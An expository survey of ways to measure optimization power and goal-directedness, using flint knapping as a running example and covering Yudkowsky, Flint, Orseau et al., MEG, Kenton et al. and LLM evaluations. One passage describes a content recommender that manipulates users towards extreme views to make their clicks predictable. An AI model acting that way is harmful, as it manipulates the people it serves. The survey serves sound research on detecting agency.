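A flint scraper does not optimize anything, but it can still be highly optimized. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to say how highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wanted a scale that would work for minds, natural selection and anything else that steers outcomes. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and give each one the probability it would have if no optimizer were at work. This is the baseline.
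2. Rank the outcomes by how much the suspected optimizer would want them.
3. Add up the baseline probabilities of the actual outcome and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the total and reverse its sign.

**optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one)**

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Optimization* that an optimizer able to hit a one-in-a-million target has about 20 bits of power.

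Somebody has to choose the baseline and the ordering, and changing either can change the score enormously. *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. If the baseline is a random arrangement of those atoms, the Corolla's score is extremely high, because hardly any arrangement is a car. If the baseline is a random reshuffling of the parts in its air conditioner, the score is much smaller, though still high, because nearly every reshuffling would leave the car without cooling. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how the whole car is arranged and the second measures only how the air conditioner's parts are arranged.

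### Twelve flakes from one face

A hypothetical split flint nodule has twelve scars along its edge, each left by a flake struck from the flat face rather than the rounded one. The possible outcomes can be ranked by the number of flakes struck from the flat face, with twelve as the best. If each flake was equally likely to be struck from either face, the probability of twelve is 1 in 4,096, so the flint scores 12 bits.

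But flakes break off more easily when the force acts on the flat face, which was Warren's point about planes of least resistance. If the stone's shape makes that face 95% likely each time, the probability of getting it twelve times is 0.95¹², or 54%, and the score is only 0.9 bits.

| Removals struck from the flat face | Score if either face is equally likely | Score if the flat face is 95% likely |
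|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 12 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 11 of 12 | 8.3 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 9 of 12 | 3.8 bits | Under 0.01 bits |
| 6 of 12 | 0.7 bits | Under 0.01 bits |

The score measures how surprising the result would be if the baseline were true. For twelve removals, the stone's shape accounts for 11.1 of the 12 bits, which leaves only 0.9 bits to attribute to a knapper. If twelve removals from the rounded face would have impressed the observer just as much, the first score drops from 12 bits to 11, because two of the 4,096 outcomes would then tie for best.

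Low scores are common without any optimizer. If outcomes vary finely enough that ties are rare, half of all unoptimized outcomes score at least 1 bit, a quarter score at least 2, and the average is about 1.4. A hundred ordinary flints would therefore total about 144 bits, so a collection's total suggests an optimizer only if it is well above 1.4 bits per stone.

### Goals fitted afterwards and results known in advance

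Choosing the pattern afterwards is a problem here too, because any outcome gets the highest possible score if someone chooses the ordering to fit it. Twelve removals that switched irregularly between the two faces would also score 12 bits if that exact sequence were the goal.

*Measuring Optimization Power* subtracts the bits needed to specify the goal from the bits of evidence. Specifying which of the 4,096 sequences the knapper wanted takes 12 bits, so nothing is left over. If "all from the flat face" is one of eight goals that seemed equally plausible beforehand, specifying it takes only 3 bits and leaves 9. Claiming that there was an optimizer at all also takes bits, as does any claim about how powerful it was. The hypothesis is worth having only if it improves predictions by more bits than it takes to specify. An archaeologist could infer the ordering from half of a collection and then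 check whether it fits the other half.

We can sometimes choose an ordering without knowing the final goal. *Optimization* gives the example of finding alien machinery in space with cables that carry electricity extremely well. We could recognise how good the cables are without knowing what the electricity was for, because moving power efficiently is useful for many purposes. A sharp edge is also useful for many jobs.

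A different objection concerns predictable results. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* mentions a program that plays checkers perfectly. If it finds its moves as mechanically as water runs downhill, its wins are no surprise, and playing checkers seems to need no optimization. Another reader replied that a known solution may still have taken optimization to produce.

The objection confuses the baseline with an observer's expectations. The baseline should be the probability of the result without the process in question, even if an observer who knows about the process expects something very different. Suppose a machine always turns the flat face of a flint towards the hammer. An engineer who understands the machine will expect all twelve removals to come from that face. But if each removal would be equally likely to come from either face without the machine, the machine still scores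 12 bits, however well the engineer understands it.

This reply works better for measuring a known optimizer than for finding an unknown one, because we can't work out what would have happened without a process until we know which process to leave out. The stones from Antarctica and the layer without people at Lagar Velho avoid this difficulty because no toolmaker was present.

Even with a good baseline, a high score does not show that anything had a goal. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that if a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does.

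### Rankings and utilities

An ordering shows which of two edges is better, but not by how much. Suppose three kinds of edge are equally likely by chance: one is useless, one lasts for three hides and one lasts for four. A knapper who always gets the three-hide edge scores 0.58 bits each time. A second knapper gets the four-hide edge half the time and the useless one the other half, which averages 0.79 bits. The second knapper scores higher but can scrape an average of only two hides per stone, compared with the first knapper's three.

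A utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, would rank the first knapper higher. But these numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, would not change any of a knapper's choices, so it should not change the score either.

One variant keeps the shape of Yudkowsky's formula but weights each outcome by its utility. If *p(y)* is the baseline probability of outcome *y*, *u(y)* is its utility and *u*ₘᵢₙ is the utility of the worst outcome, the score for reaching outcome *x* is

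**−log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − uₘᵢₙ) for outcomes at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − uₘᵢₙ) for all outcomes ]**

Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but the score behaves oddly in other ways. If three equally likely edges have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, getting the best one scores 0.93 bits. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, the best edge stands out much more but scores only 0.14 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening then raises the score to 1.58 bits, the same as the plain ranking would give.

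A simpler variant measures the proportional gain in average utility:

**(average utility with the optimizer − average utility under the baseline) ÷ size of the average under the baseline**

The score is 1 when the average rises from two hides per stone to four. If we add 100 to every utility, the averages become 102 and 104 and the score drops to 0.02, although the knapper has achieved the same thing.

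Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, suggested measuring the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would have done at least as well:

**smallest D(p ‖ p′) among all distributions p′ with at least the average utility achieved**

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes that follow *p* using a code designed for *p′*. Shifting the utility scale or changing its unit does not affect this score, and the score does not count changes that were not needed to reach the same average utility. If both faces are equally likely under the baseline, raising the flat face's share to 95% scores 1.2 bits per removal. But raising it to 100% scores infinity, because *p′* then assigns zero probability to an outcome that happens half the time under *p*. Swapping *p* and *p′* in the formula would give certainty a score of 1 bit per removal,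 matching Yudkowsky's 12 bits for twelve removals.

No formula can have every property one might want. Suppose the score must vary smoothly, stay the same when utilities are shifted or measured in a different unit, equal zero when average utility is unchanged, and rise whenever average utility rises. Suppose also that a knapper who uses each of two methods half the time must get the average of the two methods' scores. This last condition means each outcome has a fixed number and the score is the average of those numbers. Because these averages must rank every gamble in the same order as average utility does, the numbers can only be the utilities, shifted and rescaled. A measure that adds anything new must therefore break one of the conditions, and Garrabrant's breaks the one about averaging two methods' scores.

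The simple ranking is usually the better choice for ancient stones. An archaeologist can defend the claim that a sharper edge was better for cutting, but has almost no way of knowing how much better it was to the person who used it.

### Utility as a shorter description

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits in a different way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things, as Morse code does by using a single dot for "e". An outcome with probability *M(x)* ideally gets a description of −log₂ *M(x)* bits. The AI researcher John Wentworth's idea is to build the code from a model in which desirable outcomes, instead of common ones, have high probabilities:

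**M(x) = 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ Σ 2ᵘ⁽ʸ⁾**

The sum covers all possible outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three kinds of edge and invented utilities, the code looks like this:

| Edge | Utility | Probability in the model | Length of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0 | 1/11 | 3.46 bits |
| Fair | 1 | 2/11 | 2.46 bits |
| Sharp | 3 | 8/11 | 0.46 bits |

Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit, so maximizing average utility is the same as minimizing average description length. The converse also holds, because any such model defines a utility function.

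The average length is the sum of the entropy of the results, which measures how unpredictable they are, and the divergence between the results and the model. A knapper who always produces sharp edges averages 0.46 bits, all from divergence. If the knapper's results matched the model exactly, with sharp edges eight times in eleven, the divergence would be zero but the average would be 1.10 bits. Maximizing utility therefore amounts to making the world resemble the model only when the entropy is fixed, a case Wentworth discusses in connection with thermodynamics.

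These bits cannot replace Yudkowsky's. Doubling every utility would double the number of bits saved by moving from a blunt edge to a sharp one, even though the knapper's preferences would be the same. The equivalence also holds for every utility function, so it cannot help identify which one, if any, shaped a particular stone.

### From a score to odds

*Measuring Optimization Power* concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer because they would be very surprising without one. A commenter on the essay objects that the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the event would be with an optimizer. If every optimizer that might have been present would score at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against them all, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

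Turning a score into a likelihood ratio requires a model of what the optimizer does. A simple one is that it considers *N* options drawn at random from the baseline and keeps the best. Let *q* be the share of baseline outcomes that are worse than the one it kept. The probability that all *N* options fall below *q* is *q*ᴺ, so the likelihood of the best one landing at *q* is the rate at which this rises:

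**likelihood = N × qᴺ⁻¹**

With *N* = 1 there is no selection, and the likelihood is 1 for every value of *q*. The formula therefore gives the likelihood ratio for selection over no selection directly. For a flake sharper than 99% of the natural pieces in its gravel, the results are:

| Options considered (*N*) | Likelihood ratio for selection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 37 |
| 500 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

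The likelihood peaks near *N* = 100. At *N* = 1,000 the flake is evidence against selection by about 23 to 1, because the best of 1,000 pieces should be sharper.

Yudkowsky's score for this flake is 6.6 bits, since only one natural piece in 100 is at least as sharp. The likelihood ratio for an optimizer is at most 37 to 1, not 100 to 1, and it is that high only if we pick *N* to suit the flake. If every whole number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely for *N*, the average ratio is 10 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, that average makes the probability that somebody selected the flake about 1%.

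A single flake also gives a very uncertain estimate of *N*, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 370. With ten flakes, each the best of its own batch, and a combined estimate of 100, the interval narrows to about 50 to 170. The model also assumes that the chooser could always recognise the best option. A less reliable chooser might pick each option with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where *u* is the option's utility and λ measures how strongly utility affects the choice. At λ = 0 the choice is random.

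Because *N* counts the options, this model also deals with a complaint in the comments on *Optimization* that a score ignoring the number of attempts will usually favour an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Archaeologists also need to know the number of attempts, because the excavator's own selection can produce a high score. The sharpest of 70,000 natural pieces, roughly the number from the master pits at Calico, would score about 17 bits on average against the gravel it came from.

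Some recent work uses how often a system succeeds instead of a single result. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, considers outcomes that are rare under passive physics but still valid, meaning for example that they work or make sense. If their baseline probability is δ and the system achieves them with probability *P*, the measure is

**lift = (P − δ) ÷ δ**

A passive system has a lift of zero, and one that makes a rare outcome certain has a lift of about 1/δ. If twelve removals from the flat face have a baseline probability of 1 in 4,096, a knapper who makes all twelve every time has a lift of 4,095, and one who does so half the time has a lift of 2,047. Adding one and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 12 bits and 11 bits. For a rare outcome made certain, lift is Yudkowsky's score in another form. Lift is useful for detection if we can watch a system repeatedly,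 but somebody still has to supply the baseline and decide what counts as valid. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) likewise subtracts what a passive object would have brought about and takes the goal as given.

### Systems that recover from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) judges optimization by how a system behaves rather than by how improbable the result is. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps heading for the same targets when disturbed. For example, if someone removes a few walls overnight from a house under construction, the builders replace them the next day and the house still matches the plan.

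Some computer programs behave the same way. Flint describes one that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program usually still reaches the right answer. Flint treats it as recovering from any number, but with the step size in the example, recovery is certain only for guesses between 0 and about 15.8. A guess of −1 leads to the negative square root, and a guess of 30 makes the numbers grow without limit. These failures don't undermine the definition, because Flint expects every basin to have an edge.

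Billiard balls fail the test, since moving one while the others are still rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, since it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. Filan's bottle cap fails because water that has escaped does not go back in. A tree passes, since it grows towards its full size even after losing branches.

A ball in a steep valley also passes the test, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint compares this system with the same valley plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If nothing interferes, the ball reaches the bottom in both systems, so a score based on where it ends up cannot distinguish them. With 1,000 equally likely resting places, a ball at the bottom scores about 10 bits in both cases. If the baseline includes gravity, the ball scores close to zero in both.

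A ball rolling on its own stops at a barrier across the slope, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. If the ball would get past the barrier unaided only once in 100 attempts, reaching the bottom scores 6.6 bits even against a baseline that includes gravity. Flint regards the difference between the ball alone and the ball with a robot as one of degree, since the robot can cope with more kinds of disturbance and with larger ones. The robot also adds new weaknesses, because changing one bit in its memory might stop it working.

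Passing the test is not evidence of a mind, as rivers show. Angular blocks of many shapes tumble along a river bed and become rounded cobbles. If one chips, further tumbling wears the new edge smooth. The river and its stones therefore form an optimizing system with round stones as the target, though nobody wants them round. But a block stuck in a clay bank stays angular, whereas a person who wanted round stones could dig it out.

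Flint also asks how easily a system can be given a new target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it move the ball to a different place, just as robustly as before. No comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. A few words can be enough to redirect a knapper.

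Flint does not require any one part of the system to do the optimizing. A robot is easy to separate from the ball it moves, but no single part of a tree pushes the rest towards full size. For Filan's question about the liver, Flint therefore considers the whole person and the economy they work in. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This avoids some odd answers, but it does not help an archaeologist who wants to know whether a maker was involved in shaping a stone.

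The definition can also be hard to apply. Flint does not say how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. *Defining optimization*, from a wiki on optimization research, notes that a definition may settle what counts as an optimizing system but not give a practical way to check. Researchers there are also looking for methods that rely on approximations or on assumptions about the system.

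It is too late to disturb the process that made a finished stone and watch how it responds, but a core can preserve both a disturbance and the response to it. When a flake breaks off short, it leaves a step that gets in the way of later flakes, and a knapper may remove the step by striking from another direction. Falling rocks would sometimes remove a step by accident. If many cores in a collection have steps that later blows removed, followed by more flakes from the same surface, it is much more likely that someone was correcting mistakes.

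## Testing whether behaviour is better explained as an agent's

When later scars on a core remove the steps left by failed flakes, we can describe what happened in terms of a knapper's goal, such as keeping the surface fit for more flakes, or a rule with no goal in it, such as "hit whatever sticks out". Cobbles tumbling in a river roughly follow that rule too. Several computer scientists have built on an idea of Daniel Dennett's to propose ways to work out which kind of description fits a system better.

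### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that we are justified in treating something as an agent when the intentional stance is useful for predicting its behaviour.

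Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws give a stone's path directly, whereas if we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, they use a network from the Go program AlphaGo that proposes a move without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and explains a lot about its moves. Hubinger and colleagues would probably not count the network as an optimizer, because they require an internal search, but the intentional stance suits it well.

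Finding a goal consistent with a system's behaviour is too easy to count as a test. A test must also compare the goal with a rival explanation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) sets out which beliefs we can consistently attribute to a system, but acknowledges that its framework does not determine which attributions are better or more natural.

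### Agents against devices

For Orseau and colleagues, the rival is a device, a system that a direct rule from inputs to outputs describes better than a goal does. They consider a system that receives an observation at each step and responds with an action. Nobody knows which goal or which rule to try, so they average over many of each. The agent mixture, M_g, is the average probability that the possible goal-seeking agents would have taken the observed actions, given what the system observed. The device mixture, M_d, is the same average for the possible devices. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

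**P(agent | actions) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)**

The experiment used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to what is in the next square and to their own last move. The square can hold one of six things and there are four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations, or contexts. With four possible responses to each, there are about 280 trillion fixed rules. Each device can also depart from its rule some of the time.

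Each agent wants to reach one of the balloons but makes mistakes. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since nobody knows how error-prone the agent is, the method gives every value of ε from 0 to 1 equal weight. If the triangle makes *k* best moves in *T* steps towards a particular balloon, the result is

**probability = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × 1/b for each best move × 1/(4 − b) for each other move**

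Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*, and *b* is the number of moves that tie for best at a given step. If each of ten moves is the single best one towards the magenta balloon, the probability is 1/11. If two of the ten are wrong, it falls to 1/4,455.

### Ten good moves

Suppose we see those ten perfect moves. The four balloons are equally likely goals, so the agent mixture gives the moves a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. The total may be a little higher, because the moves are also possible under the other three goals.

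The device mixture has to learn its rule from the moves themselves. The first time a context occurs, each of the four actions has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle responds in the same way each time the context comes up again, the probability of that response rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. A straight walk across an open floor keeps the triangle in one context for all ten steps, which gives

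**1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286**

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least (1/44) ÷ (1/44 + 1/286), or 0.87.

In a corridor shaped like a staircase, the triangle alternates between moving right and moving up, so the steps divide evenly between two contexts. The device mixture now has to learn a response for each context from five examples. It assigns each set of five moves a probability of 1/56, or 1/3,136 for both sets together, and the probability of an agent rises to at least 0.986. The extra corners don't lower the probability that the agent mixture assigns to the moves, because one goal explains the moves in both directions.

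A figure of 0.87 seems high for a straight walk, since a puck sliding across ice would also move in a straight line. This is partly because there were only four possible goals. With 26 equally likely goals, the agent mixture's guaranteed share would fall to 1/286, and the minimum probability of an agent would be one half. The even prior also raises the figure. The moves favour an agent by at least 6.5 to 1, but if only about one such object in a hundred were an agent, a ratio of 6.5 to 1 would give a probability of about 6%.

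### What the triangle did

The longer paths that Orseau and colleagues tested gave much more decisive results.

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Fastest route to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
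| Heading for one balloon, then for another | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still looked like the work of an agent because the blue balloon was hard to reach. A device that reacts only to the next square is unlikely to get there by chance. By contrast, the rule "turn right at a wall" covers everything the wall-follower does, so there is no need to say that it wants to avoid walls.

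The agent explanation at first failed on the path with two destinations. People often change their minds on the way somewhere, but the model assumed a fixed goal, so half of the journey counted as a string of mistakes. This made the path about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change goals with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step *t*, and the odds heavily favoured an agent.

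The formula penalizes the agent explanation for letting agents change their goals, which could otherwise make it fit any behaviour. Allowing changes makes a path that never changes direction less probable by a factor of at most *t* + 1, which is 26 after 25 steps. Each actual change lowers the probability further, so a triangle that seemed to want a different balloon every few steps would soon look like a device, or like neither an agent nor a device.

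The method gave a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, but that only means a device was the better of two poor explanations. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would have made the path about 20 times more probable than the device mixture did.

### How devices can absorb agents

The devices in the grid are very simple, and it might seem fairer to include every device that a computer program could describe. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with a method originated by Ray Solomonoff, which gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs count for more. With enough data, the weighted mixture of programs learns to predict any behaviour that a program can produce.

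One of these programs, however, is a planner, which takes a goal and works out the best action at each step, as an agent would. The planner is still a rule from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. If it takes *k* bits to write down, the device mixture must give an agent's behaviour at least 1/2ᵏ of the probability that the agent mixture gives it, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2ᵏ to 1. A planner of only ten bits, which is unrealistically short, would limit the odds to about 1,000 to 1, even if we watched the system for years.

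One solution is to penalise programs for running time as well as length, so that devices are penalised for planning. However, the agent mixture's planning isn't penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals, from 2⁻ˡ to 2⁻²ˡ. This would reduce the bias towards agents, but they don't explain why doubling is the correct amount. They also accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge.

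Kenton and colleagues have two other objections. A single choice between two options already has such a short description that citing a goal can't shorten it. The method also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it could wrongly attribute agency to something that works by accident, like the rock that happens to fit a pipe.

### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett's idea, but it introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does.

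Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation works like this:

1. Choose the decision, which is the way the mouse goes, and a utility function, which here gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
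3. From these models, pick the one that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour.
4. Compare its predictions with random guesses.

If *p* is the probability that the chosen model gives to the action the mouse takes, and *n* is the number of available actions, the score for one decision is

**MEG = average of [ln p − ln(1/n)]**

The best model here predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while a random guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, so the 80% mouse gets about 28% of the perfect score.

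The models have the same form as the unreliable chooser in the previous section, and we fit how strongly utility affects the choice to the mouse's behaviour. If we doubled the value of the cheese, the fitted strength would halve and the score would stay the same.

Random behaviour scores zero. The maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of possible moves at each one. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only best policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation). For ten steps with four possible moves, the maximum is 13.9 nats, or 20 bits. A longer task can therefore produce a higher score just because it involves more decisions, which makes scores from tasks of different lengths hard to compare.

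A system also scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. A cockerel may crow before every sunrise, but crowing makes no difference to the sun, so the cockerel scores zero for the goal of making the sun rise. A test based on prediction alone would not rule out that goal, because crowing and sunrise are reliably correlated.

The measure also gives a score of 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because missing the cheese every time takes as much information as finding it every time. This score makes sense if we want to know whether the outcome was an accident, but it is odd to describe the mouse as pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could instead be made negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

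They also prove a result that helps explain why we can look for a goal without knowing its final purpose. If a decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. Suppose a knapper's blows affect dinner only through the flakes they produce. Then any evidence that the blows were aimed at dinner is also evidence that they were aimed at some feature of the flakes, which an archaeologist can still examine.

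Random guessing is a poor baseline for stones, though. If we treated the choice of face on a split nodule as a decision, a nodule whose shape favoured the flat face 95% of the time would score 0.71 bits per flake, even if no person was involved.

### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated walker in a four-by-ten grid. The walker starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes it up one square. It gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

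One experiment made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four, and calculated the score of the best possible walker for each size. It scored the walker against the real reward, then used a neural network to search for the reward that would best explain the walker's behaviour.

| Size setting for the goal | Score with the real reward | Score with a fitted reward |
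|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score with the real reward fell as the goal grew, except for a slight rise at the last step. A larger goal makes the task easier, so more policies do well and doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score with a fitted reward stayed high because the walker always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so it looked strongly directed at those few squares and indifferent to the others. The fitted scores are only lower limits, since the network may not find the best explanation. It evidently failed to find it in the first row, where the real reward explains the behaviour better.

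In the other experiment, the walker made random mistakes. With the real reward, its score was 2.4 at an error rate of 10% and 0.2 at 50%. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a walker that is right most of the time, probably because the models assign lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, while this walker was just as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. With a fitted reward, the score at a 10% error rate was 26.1. A low score for one suspected goal can therefore result from a wrong model of mistakes rather than from the system lacking a goal.

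The score also covers only the situations the system met. If two walkers follow nearly identical policies but turn in different directions at the start, they may spend the rest of the time in different parts of the grid and get very different scores.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition of goal-directedness into an intervention test. They change what a system's actions do and check whether its behaviour changes too.

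Their mouse is standing on ice, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction to the one it chooses. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, if it heads right, and 30% if it heads left. If we make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time, heading left becomes the better choice, at 70%. If the mouse switches to the left after enough trials to learn about the new ice, then its old habit of going right depended on where that took it, whereas a clockwork mouse that had always turned right would keep doing so.

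Two further interventions show what the mouse is after:

- To find out whether it values being on the right for its own sake, we can hand out cheese without regard to where it stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.
- To find out whether it was adjusting for the sake of the consequences at all, we can make its choice have no effect on where it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese has no reason to respond to the cheese's location any more. If it still does, something other than the consequences is driving the response.

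Kenton and colleagues can label each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither by running such experiments on every part of it. Any difference in behaviour is enough, so a mouse whose choices shift by a few percentage points counts as an agent as fully as one that switches sides completely.

Small differences are hard to detect. If a mouse went right 50% of the time before the change and 55% afterwards, we would need roughly 1,600 trials under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Strictly, the test assumes we can measure the mouse's settled behaviour exactly, which would take infinitely many trials.

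Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way, that experimenters can change each part of the world as they like, and that separate agents do not share the same goal. When a person and a robot are working for exactly the same outcome, the procedure merges them into one agent. It would presumably also merge two knappers making one tool together.

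As with the thermostat, whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether we include the process that created it. Many AI systems learn by trial and error and then stop learning. Kenton and colleagues generally count such a system as an agent only when its training is included.

This matters for a program that recommends content, which might push people towards extreme views because those views make their clicks easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks, and an earlier analysis had judged this safe. But if the model was built from records of past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, and training would then produce a different program. By the intervention test, that means the program is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

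MacDermott and colleagues object that the test requires someone to decide which variables describe the rules of the world, such as how slippery the ice is, and which describe a single trial. The same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on whether the diagram shows the rules separately. They prefer a graded score, but acknowledge that theirs may not hold in new situations, and suggest calculating it before and after an intervention. This would combine the strengths of both methods, if the system is still available for experiments.

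### Learning to recognise a policy with a goal

All these methods take a lot of computing for anything larger than a toy world. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose something cheaper. They compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen. In the first, somebody draws a reward at random and finds a policy that is nearly the best for it. In the second, somebody draws the policy itself at random. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

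**goal-directedness = P(policy | random reward, then solved) ÷ P(policy | drawn at random)**

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, this ratio equals the odds that the policy came from a reward. A program trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart can therefore estimate the score. If it gives a 90% probability that a policy came from a reward, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and solved for a policy that maximised a reward in half of them. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that maximised a reward did this less often and tended to keep more states within reach. Tests based on these clues would miss some agents. For example, a program trained on worlds where staying put is usually a waste of time would classify a guard as aimless if the guard's goal was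 to stay at one post.

They also tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies with feedback on every word or word fragment in a text, and others with feedback on just one fragment, to roughly imitate a rare reward. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the type of training detectably affects a model's internal activity, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because sparse feedback on a text only loosely resembles having a distant goal.

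### Tests on language models

A system can also fail because it lacks ability or has bad luck. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that the best poker player may lose to better cards. Judging by results alone would confuse weak or unlucky agents with systems that are not trying.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

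**goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)**

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measurements are imprecise. If there are three blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, a tower of two picked at random averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the tallest two averages 16.25. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16 centimetres but actually averages 15.5. It scores 0.5, because it achieves half the improvement over random choice that it is capable of. A less capable model that could average at most 15.5 centimetres would score 1 for the same towers.

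To estimate the models' abilities, the team gave them parts of the task separately, such as measuring a single block, and simulated how well they would do on the full task if they used the same skill. In the spring of 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all long since superseded. Most fell short of full goal-directedness in at least some tasks. Every model whose measurements the team compared took fewer when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

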